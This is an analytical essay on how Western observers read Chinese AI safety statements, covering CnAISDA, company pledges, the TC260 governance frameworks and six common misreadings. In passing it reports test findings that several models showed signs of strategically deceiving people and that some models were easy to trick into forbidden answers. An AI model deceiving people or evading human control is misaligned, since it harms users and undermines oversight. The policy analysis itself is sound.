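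Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared this text with the commitments that sixteen companies from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. He found similar promises and some identical wording, which suggested that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. But the Seoul signatories had mainly agreed to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to say what they would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese companies put more emphasis on securing data and infrastructure, and added a promise about open-source models. Singer suspected that thresholds looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

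He was still hopeful, for two reasons. First, China often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the party's own language, shortly before joining the international effort. Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative, for example, about two weeks before China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. Second, the same industry alliance had organised a pledge in 2019 and 2020 that laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a voluntary pledge could lead to regulation.

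Singer thought that more Chinese companies might sign the Seoul commitments at the next summit, in Paris. 01.AI and MiniMax did, joining Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not sign.

### CnAISDA: many experts and no staff

CnAISDA began in February 2025 at the same Paris summit. For months, some Chinese experts had wanted a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several of them responded enthusiastically when the American researcher Max Tegmark raised the idea. Rival groups then set up institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's official institute. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) assessed existing bodies that might serve as that counterpart, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry.

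CnAISDA is a coalition of Tsinghua University, the Beijing and Shanghai laboratories, CAICT and others, so the government did not have to choose a winner among them. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has little connection with AI but helps run more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or may represent the interests of development against members who care more about safety.

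Fu Ying wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support". *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the same three authors, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has since confirmed this publicly. Despite this support, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and only an English-language website, while the British institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and had more than 100 full-time staff by 2025. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Its Chinese name, which calls it a research network, describes it better than the English "association".

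CnAISDA was also set up mainly as a contact point for other countries' institutes. Many observers had expected a body with domestic duties after the party's 2024 call for an AI safety supervision system. Some of CnAISDA's members test models for dangerous capabilities, as the British institute does, but CnAISDA itself does not.

The organisers handed out a bilingual document at the launch, so readers can compare what they told Chinese and foreign audiences. Both versions refer to AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This went further than the French and Indian governments, which had not discussed loss of control when they announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier. The English version has "early warning thresholds", while the Chinese has only early warning (预警). The English is slightly firmer, because setting a threshold would require deciding what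 counts as too dangerous.

Fu Ying also used the occasion to defend Chinese products. She disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about the danger of releasing powerful models openly, arguing that openness makes problems easier to detect. The argument is reasonable, but someone promoting Chinese open models would also make it.

As an early test of the association's influence at home, Singer, Elmgren and Guest proposed watching how seriously China's top leaders discussed frontier safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, and whether any concrete commitments followed.

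### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

Li Qiang launched the Action Plan at that conference on 26 July 2025. It stresses international collaboration and help for countries with little AI capacity. Li also announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. In September, he presented another initiative in New York to spread AI through other countries' economies, as AI+ was doing in China.

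By the standard they had set in June, Singer, Elmgren and Guest were not very impressed. In their AI Frontiers article, they described the plan as a rival to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and concluded that China still ranked frontier safety below development and growth. They did credit CnAISDA with well-attended panels on subjects that were probably new to many in the audience, such as how to verify safety claims and the risks of AI agents. Colville responded to the plan in an article for the China Media Project, where he argued that if China was promising to guide the safe development of AI worldwide, foreigners urgently needed to know what it meant by "safe".

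The plan fits well with the interpretation that the safety statements are positioning to gain influence. It is poor evidence about fear of losing control of AI, since a government could want to share the technology with poorer countries with or without that fear.

### Are Chinese and Western tests converging?

At the same conference, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the more technical Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out how developers should monitor and manage severe risks from general-purpose models. *Chinese AI*, an episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution featuring Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, calls it the first comprehensive framework of its kind in China.

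The laboratory and Concordia also applied the framework to about 20 Chinese and Western models and published a report of roughly 100 pages. They used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and signs that several might deceive people strategically. Chinese researchers had previously paid little attention to such dangers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in issue 422 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories, and put "China cares about the same safety risks as us" in the headline (Clark, 2025). Anthropic wants America to stay ahead of China, so he had no obvious commercial reason to praise Chinese safety work.

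The shared software makes the results easier to compare, but it also makes their similarity less surprising, because someone who borrows a foreign test will tend to look for the dangers its designers had in mind. The researchers still chose to run the tests and to publish unflattering results about Chinese models. The word "China" in Clark's headline is harder to justify, because no company had to pass these tests before releasing a model. The internet regulator did have mandatory tests, but they put political content first.

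CAICT's record is a better guide to official testing, and it is uneven. In a report that ChinAI translated, CAICT found that attempts to induce harmful answers tripled the rate of such answers from one Chinese reasoning model. But Concordia AI notes that the results CAICT published during 2025 covered only invented facts and the security of coding models, which was less than CAICT had originally planned. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects.

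### Two versions of an official framework

In September 2024 TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the internet regulator, released the first AI Safety Governance Framework. It released a second version a year later with the national computer emergency centre. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the second version a "standards roadmap" because officials may turn its nearly thirty risks and their remedies into detailed technical rules.

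| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | A brief, vague reference to changing views on employment | A warning that demand for traditional labour will fall significantly |
| Open models | Less attention | Defects that spread to other products; criminals who train "malicious models" |
| Weapons | Less detail | Terrorists could obtain nuclear, biological or chemical knowledge; developers should keep such material out of training data |
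| Loss of control | Less detail | People must keep the final decision; "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations |
| Grading risks | No grading system | Grades that depend on a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use |

Some of the remedies are thin. For open models, the drafters say only that developers should do more to assess how security flaws spread. But Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the second version had brought existential risks, such as AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour, into policy.

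Sheehan and Singer then asked whether officials had written the document for foreigners. It had an official English translation, and its drafters said they had produced the first version to carry out Xi's international initiative. However, they released the second version during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. The first version had also led to action at home. Within four months, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, soon took effect. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, which makes it more likely to reflect what officials actually think.

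Progress on the newer risks has been slower. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. In March 2026 it set up the working group that Zhou Bowen chairs, but by that spring it had not updated its list of standards. Its six priorities for 2026 included AI agents, guardrails and chatbots that imitate people. Loss of control is not listed among them, though the work on agents may cover part of it.

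### Promising, misleading or converging?

Singer, Elmgren and Guest thought CnAISDA was promising but weak, Colville thought apparent agreement on safety hid political control, and Clark thought testing methods were converging. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things: an institution, binding rules and research. A Chinese laboratory can test models for deception while a regulator tests them for their answers about Taiwan.

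They lead to different expectations, though. Singer's precedents suggest that voluntary promises on frontier safety will turn into regulation, while Colville would expect binding rules to remain mainly concerned with political content. The binding rules so far fit Colville's view, since they cover content, labelling and companion chatbots, and don't require any company to show that its model would not resist shutdown. The growth in research supports Clark's view. Concordia's database listed 50 to 60 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023.

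Better Chinese tests would not answer all of Colville's concerns. He points out that some Western lists of catastrophic risks include AI that helps an authoritarian government shape public opinion. A model could pass every test for loss of control and still pose this risk. Here he and Clark disagree about what safety is for, and more evidence about Chinese scientists will not settle that disagreement.

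Observers' access to the people involved affects these interpretations too. Singer arranges unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, and his paper on CnAISDA draws on dozens of interviews. He therefore knows more about those people than Colville could learn from technical standards, but he also has more reason to hope they succeed.

### Sheehan's route to "AI safety in parallel"

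Sheehan's writing helps track the change because he kept returning to the same question. In August 2024 he could not yet tell which risks the party had in mind. He thought a binding agreement was unlikely, but that the United States and China might share a narrow set of safety techniques if both recognised a common threat, much as the United States had given the Soviet Union technology to prevent accidental nuclear explosions.

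By October 2025 the second framework's drafters had partly answered his question by naming weapons and loss of control. He and Singer still judged that China gave more weight to development "in both rhetoric and practice". But they thought the technical detail might be giving substance to talk about safety that had been mostly symbolic.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and their governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Two months later *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other did. The two countries would tell each other about new threats and share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control. Some safety techniques also make a model more capable, so each side would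 have to weigh what it shared. Sheehan would probably share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary.

Sheehan's proposal makes the sincerity of Chinese statements less important. Americans could not simply believe a Chinese official who said that his government took a risk "very seriously", but in a long technical conversation they could usually tell whether the other side had thought about the risk and worked on safeguards. Sheehan wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding, but he does not expect them to trust each other's intentions.

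This would have been an informative test in May 2024, when the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva. The Americans brought technical specialists, the Chinese sent mostly people who worked on foreign affairs, and the talks stalled. An American who judged China by that meeting would have concluded that its officials were not ready to discuss the details, even though Yao had been discussing them for years. If Beijing now sends its best-informed scientists, the Americans will learn what those scientists understand but may overestimate how much the ministries understand. Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk does not guarantee action, and would combine what the Americans hear with an analysis of China's interests.

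He also insists that the dialogue must not be used to trade safety measures for chips, and says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want nothing else. Refusing to make that trade would help test the view that Chinese safety statements are positioning for relief from chip export controls, because officials who cared only about the controls would have little reason to keep attending.

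### Who changed their view?

| Observer | When | What changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wider American debate | After January 2025 | From surprise at DeepSeek to wider recognition that Chinese developers are strong | DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models |
| Singer | January to autumn 2025 | From a "surprising consensus" among companies to doubt that they would act on it | Unfulfilled promises; CnAISDA's lack of resources |
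| Colville | 2024 to July 2025 | From reporting Sheehan's view that *anquan* was moving closer to Western usage to disputing it | The regulator's content standards; answers from Chinese chatbots |
| Clark | July 2025 | Judged that Chinese and Western researchers were finding similar risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests |
| Sheehan | August 2024 to October 2025 | From uncertainty about which risks officials meant to a clearer list | The second governance framework |
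| Sheehan | July 2026 | From exchanges that depend on recognising a common threat to exchanges that each side wants for its own security | The planned government dialogue; China's experience of regulating AI |

The observers revised their views of companies, officials and institutions, about which 2025 had produced much more new evidence. None of these changes concerned whether a particular scientist meant what he said.

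### Which promises have the companies kept?

| Promise | Signatories | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024: publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks | Zhipu; later MiniMax and 01.AI | None had published one by July 2026 |
| December 2024: red-teaming, openness and internal responsibility for safety | Seventeen Chinese companies | Partial: five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results of safety tests in the year to May 2026 |
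| July 2025: a slightly stronger version, with more on frontier risks | A group that did not include DeepSeek | Too vague for outsiders to check fully |
| February 2026: safety of AI agents | Thirteen Chinese companies | The industry alliance was testing cloud services by spring, but this does not show whether each signatory complied |

The Seoul promise is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, in which the podcast's host describes a two-week visit in July 2026, treats the missing frameworks as a real failure. Western companies have also complied unevenly with the Seoul commitments, and the host notes that Anthropic has weakened its policy by dropping firm promises about what it would do if a model became too dangerous.

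His best guess is that the Chinese companies regard setting standards as the government's job, and that a company publishing its own might seem to be overstepping. If so, a missing framework is weaker evidence of indifference. But Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI knew how Chinese regulation worked when they signed. Shanghai AI Laboratory also published a framework without apparent trouble, though a state-backed laboratory may have more freedom than a start-up.

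The models are another kind of evidence. Concordia's public website scores 47 leading models on capability and safety, and Chinese models do worse on safety than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The host argues that most of the difference between American and Chinese developers would disappear without those two companies. FAR.AI, an American research group, found Chinese models easier to trick into giving forbidden answers than Google's or xAI's, so some of the gap would probably remain.

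The Chinese government has been more willing than the companies to accept costs. In 2023 it kept Chinese chatbots off the market for about six months while officials wrote standards, though these mainly covered content. The mandatory standard for AI agents that regulators began drafting in 2026 could turn some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. DeepSeek, which signed in December 2024 but not in July 2025, would then have to comply too.

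## Which misreadings recur?

Most mistakes about Chinese AI safety statements start from accurate quotations. Readers then misjudge how many people share the opinion, whether it has become policy, or why the speaker holds it. Six such errors recur. Some make a US-China agreement look easier than it would be, some make it look hopeless, and a few can do either.

### Taking a few scientists for "China"

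In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by prominent people in both countries. They looked for Chinese statements by searching for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They kept statements that acknowledged extreme risks, but they did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. They concluded that "major technical officials and policymakers in both countries have acknowledged extreme risks".

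The conclusion is true, but a search for "existential risk" finds only people who use the phrase. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge this in the body of their paper, where they attribute fear of existential risk to an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars. The abstract, though, mentions only "experts in both countries", so people who read no further won't learn that these scholars are a minority.

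Observers are tempted to attribute individual scientists' views to "China" because it is shorter than a list of names, and because scientists with state posts look like national representatives. Sheehan avoided this error in his 2024 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. He took Gao Wen's 2021 paper as a sign that some influential scientists were thinking about catastrophe, and added that it was at first unclear whether their concerns were reaching the government.

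Even a single research centre can publish different views. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's centre for international security (CISS), has called on the two countries to address "the existential risks of AI" together. An article from the same centre advises the public not to be "paralyzed by doomsday prophecies" and calls a unified framework for governing AI risk neither achievable nor necessary. The two positions are compatible, but each would give a foreign reader a quite different impression of the centre's views.

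A simple check is to replace "China" with the name of the person or institution that spoke. Jack Clark's headline "China cares about the same safety risks as us" would become "Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tested for the same risks as us", which is accurate.

This error mostly makes observers more hopeful about cooperation, because foreigners tend to quote worried scientists. It can also make them less hopeful. In September 2026 an analyst at the research firm Omdia said that "China is definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). That was a fair summary of the foreign ministry's position, but not evidence of the scientists' views.

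### Counting one statement several times

MIRI's memo is a good place to look for this error because its footnotes let readers trace each quotation. MIRI's July 2026 version has twelve entries, and the table shows where some of them come from.

| Item in the memo | First source | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng: superintelligence has no practical reason to protect people | Briefing to the UN Security Council, July 2023 | Ambassador Zhang Jun's "stop button" remark, a separate entry, comes from a Council briefing the same month |
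| Zeng: "as humans see ants" | Interview of March 2024, on Concordia's website | Wasil and Durgin quote a very similar remark and date it to 2023 |
| Zeng: no practical way to keep superintelligence safe | Senator Sanders's panel, April 2026 | Same speaker as the two rows above |
| Li Qiang: a global framework "as soon as possible" | Speech in Shanghai, July 2025 | Li launched the Global AI Governance Action Plan there, and the memo quotes the plan separately |
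| Support for a UN institution to govern AI | Foreign ministry initiative, October 2023 | Wasil and Durgin quote the same sentence |

The twelve entries quote eight named Chinese speakers. Four are officials representing one government, so their agreement is unsurprising. The other four are Yao, Zeng, Xiao and Xue Lan. Three of them work at Tsinghua, and three help lead CnAISDA. The memo credits all three CnAISDA leaders with concerns about "the deadly potential of superhuman AI", but the quotation that follows is from Yao alone. Xue's only quotation is about fragmented international agreements. The memo therefore quotes three experts on the danger itself, one of them repeatedly.

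Zeng's two remarks about ants may come from different occasions, or one of the dates may be wrong. Either way, neither remark adds much to the other. The longer excerpt in Wasil and Durgin also has a different emphasis, because Zeng goes on to say that the biggest obstacle to coexistence "lies in humans, not AI".

The April version of the MIRI memo had a less obvious kind of double counting. It included *The Economist*'s interpretation of China's Third Plenum decision, so anyone who treated the article and the decision as separate evidence would have counted the same evidence twice. The passage had been removed by July.

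Different attributions can also make one paper look like several. Sheehan credits an early warning about self-improving machines to Gao, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* discusses a 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun and six colleagues, and Wasil and Durgin quote computer scientists at Peking University. All three appear to refer to the same paper, which Gao and Huang co-wrote.

Seeing the same quotation repeatedly feels like confirmation, and people who compile quotations start with what is already available in English. Tracing each quotation to its first source and then sorting the list by speaker and date corrects for this. The documented cases mostly make Chinese concern look more widespread than the evidence shows. But much of the worldwide coverage of the hostile reaction to Dario Amodei's essay in September 2026 also went back to just two state newspapers and one foreign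 ministry spokesman.

### Treating a draft or a plan as settled

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that the standards committee TC260 mentioned the possibility of people using AI to create chemical or biological weapons when it updated a safety standard for generative AI in 2024. The committee removed this from a later draft.

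An observer who read only the earlier text might have wrongly reported that China was starting to regulate AI's role in weapons, while one who read only the later draft might have wrongly concluded that Chinese regulators had never thought about it. The deleted mention of the danger reappeared in the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025.

In its requirements, the same committee also told companies to pay attention to models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". Wasil and Durgin rightly quote this passage as evidence of official concern. But Siddiqui and colleagues note that the committee revised the standard significantly during their study, so an analyst needs to say which version a quotation comes from.

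New wording makes news and is translated quickly, but few people notice deletions. It helps to check whether any Chinese document is a draft, whether a later version exists, and whether it is binding.

People who fear China make a similar mistake with industrial plans. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, examined six popular reasons for thinking that China is catching up with America or winning the race. Qian argues that people who give these reasons mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and examples for the overall situation.

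The Chinese government treats data as a strategic national asset. This reflects an ambition, but some foreigners infer from it that China has an advantage in training AI. Much of the recent progress at the frontier comes from specialised training after a model has learned from ordinary text. Qian finds that the Chinese industry supplying data for this stage is very young, and that Chinese laboratories still buy such data.

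People mistake a resource, such as electricity, for a capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power does not replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. People also mistake the return of a few famous researchers from America for a general movement home. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

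Qian attributes these errors to anxiety, arguing that people who are afraid of losing a race believe evidence that confirms their fear. Presumably, people who badly want an agreement are likewise inclined to see a draft standard as the beginning of one. It is a mistake to treat a plan as if it had already been carried out, but a plan is still evidence of what officials want. Some Chinese plans quickly become rules, as the standards on labelling AI-generated content did.

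### Swinging between "unconcerned" and "convinced"

In October 2026, a ChinaTalk author described two claims they kept hearing. The first is that China is intrinsically less worried about AI risk, and that the party regards talk of doom as Western paranoia or a plot to hold China back. The second is that China has now been won over to AI safety, which becomes a popular claim once or twice a year, when someone like Xi gives a speech or China launches an international initiative. The author saw evidence for both but thought the reality was messier, with a shortage of money limiting safety work more than ideology does.

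In 2026, news coverage alternated between Chinese optimism about AI and Chinese concern about its risks. In March, The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) described Chinese policymakers and the public as highly optimistic. In July, Xi called for measures to forestall loss of control, and *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported his appeal for a global effort. In September, Beijing attacked Amodei's proposal, and coverage returned to Chinese scepticism. In November, the party journal *Qiushi* published a warning about human survival.

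Chinese opinion probably remained a fairly stable mixture over the nine months rather than reversing three times, and each report described one part of it. Even the July speech was only partly conciliatory. Ng and Chan also report that Xi repeated his objection to "overstretching" national security, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions.

Journalists report events, so the swing is hard to avoid for readers who rely only on news. It is better to ask what has changed apart from the speech. One contributor to DigiChina's forum on Xi's remarks suggested watching whether the remarks led to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry. Concordia's monthly count of Chinese safety papers is useful because it is less likely to jump after each speech.

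Another way to avoid the swing is to compare whole documents, as Siddiqui and colleagues did. In April 2024 they gathered 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told people at home. Researchers fluent in both languages read the texts line by line, extracted 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or governance method they dealt with. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and resolved any differences through discussion.

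They called the overlap strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if it partly agreed but had important differences, and weak if the two sides mostly understood or emphasised a subject differently.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing officials, companies and experts together |
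| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluation of models; testing by simulated attack |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; legal liability; pilot projects |

These results show partial agreement. They also show that a label like "dangerous capabilities" can cover very different things. The question in the American documents was whether an AI system would make it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than the internet already does. The Chinese think tank CAICT included hazardous chemicals in its tests as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The scientists' main fear is that models will copy themselves or evade human control. Siddiqui and colleagues found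 some Chinese concern about this, but far more discussion of it in the American documents.

The comparison has weaknesses. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that his successor has revoked. Of the 241 Chinese passages, 115 came from companies. The study therefore largely compares Chinese companies with the Biden administration. Some of its Chinese documents came from a Concordia survey, so its sample partly reflects Concordia's selection. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the study was meant to find promising subjects for dialogue. These weaknesses don't make the findings wrong, but the findings describe early 2024 and should not be quoted as the two countries' positions today.

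### Explaining opinions by culture

Liang Fang of Concordia AI gave Lily Kuo of *The New York Times* a cultural explanation for Chinese calm about AI. When *The Straits Times* reprinted Kuo's report, an AI-generated summary at the top presented this explanation as fact, without attribution: "Chinese culture sees AI as a part of nature, not a destructive force".

Other writers make the argument at greater length. In *Daoist Roots for a Grounded AI*, published a few days after Xi's speech in July, Warwick Powell contrasts an American ambition to imitate and surpass human intelligence with a more modest Chinese approach that he thinks resonates with Daoism. Bertrand (2026) argues in *What's left for us after AI?* that Western fear of AI comes partly from treating intelligence as what makes us human, and that Chinese tradition never treated it that way.

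The best evidence for a cultural difference comes from *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which asked Chinese, European American and African American respondents to imagine their ideal AI. On average, the Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI than the European Americans did, and more important to feel connected to it. They were also more willing to accept AI with some autonomy, spontaneity or emotion.

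Ge and colleagues' finding about preferences does not show that Chinese people are unafraid of losing control of AI. Someone might like the idea of a warm and spontaneous household robot and still fear a superintelligence that no one can switch off. Ge and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and warn against treating cultures as uniform, noting that some regions of China are more individualistic than others.

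The old texts do not support a single view of technology either. A book excerpt in Big Think (2025) notes that the *Zhuangzi*, a founding work of Daoism, warns against "clever machines", while Buddhists were among the first to adopt printing. Modern Chinese philosophers also disagree. Some have found a place for AI within Confucian ethics, but Bertrand reports that Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks giving AI human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". A writer can therefore find a Chinese tradition to explain almost any opinion about AI.

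Cultural explanations fail because they cannot account for differences among Chinese scientists. Zeng, Gao, Huang and Zhang Bo all grew up with the same traditions, yet Zeng puts safety first and Gao puts development first. Since 2015, Huang has written about machines that might surpass the human brain, the ambition Powell considers typically American. A tradition more than two thousand years old also cannot explain why these scientists' concern grew so quickly after ChatGPT appeared.

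Chinese optimism also has more specific explanations. An article in the magazine Asterisk cites a Stanford report in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents, but fewer than 45 per cent of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The article connects this enthusiasm with memories of the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and suggests that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in people who lived through them. According to Minval Politika, someone quoted in Kuo's report said it is hard to convince the party that something living in a computer threatens it, because the Chinese authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity or take away people's phones. If Chan is right that the difference comes mainly from computing power and expectations about timing, Chinese attitudes could change within a few years as the technology improves.

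Cultural explanations appeal to people because they are tidy and sound respectful. According to the book excerpt, stories about a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese thought can also serve business interests and geopolitical aims. In the debate over an agreement, cultural explanations usually support the case for rivalry, because if indifference to AI risk were part of Chinese culture, there would be little point in presenting Chinese officials with evidence.

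### Dismissing every state-linked statement as propaganda

Thomas Mahnken suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risk in China. His suspicion could at least be disproved. Some people protect the same belief by disregarding any statement from a person or newspaper with ties to the state. Nearly all of China's senior AI scientists have such ties, so these people dismiss almost all the evidence without examining it.

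A reader who ignores *Global Times* altogether misses that it publicised the danger of AI and then rejected an American remedy. On 10 September 2026 a Chinese news site carried a report from the paper under a headline about a "doomsday warning", which Cowhig translated. The report relayed what three Anthropic researchers had told the American outlet Axios, that AI might escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. Three days later *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook.

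A determined sceptic can explain away both articles, since the first frightened people about American companies and the second defended Chinese ones. Such a sceptic assumes in advance that every Chinese statement is equally likely whether or not the speaker is sincere. Under that assumption, Bayes' rule implies that someone who starts out 10 per cent confident that a scientist means what he says will still be 10 per cent confident after a hundred warnings.

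Dismissing these statements as party messaging is tempting because it is partly justified. The party does control the newspapers that publish them, and officials sometimes tell prominent people what to say. It also saves a lot of work, since observers can dismiss Chinese texts without reading them. Observers can avoid this habit by deciding, before the next statement appears, what a sincere scientist would say or do that an insincere one probably wouldn't. If they can't think of an example, they are no longer judging the evidence.

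This error clearly favours rivalry, and Chinese readers can make it just as easily. A reader in Beijing who disregards everyone with a commercial interest would also have to disregard the three Anthropic researchers.
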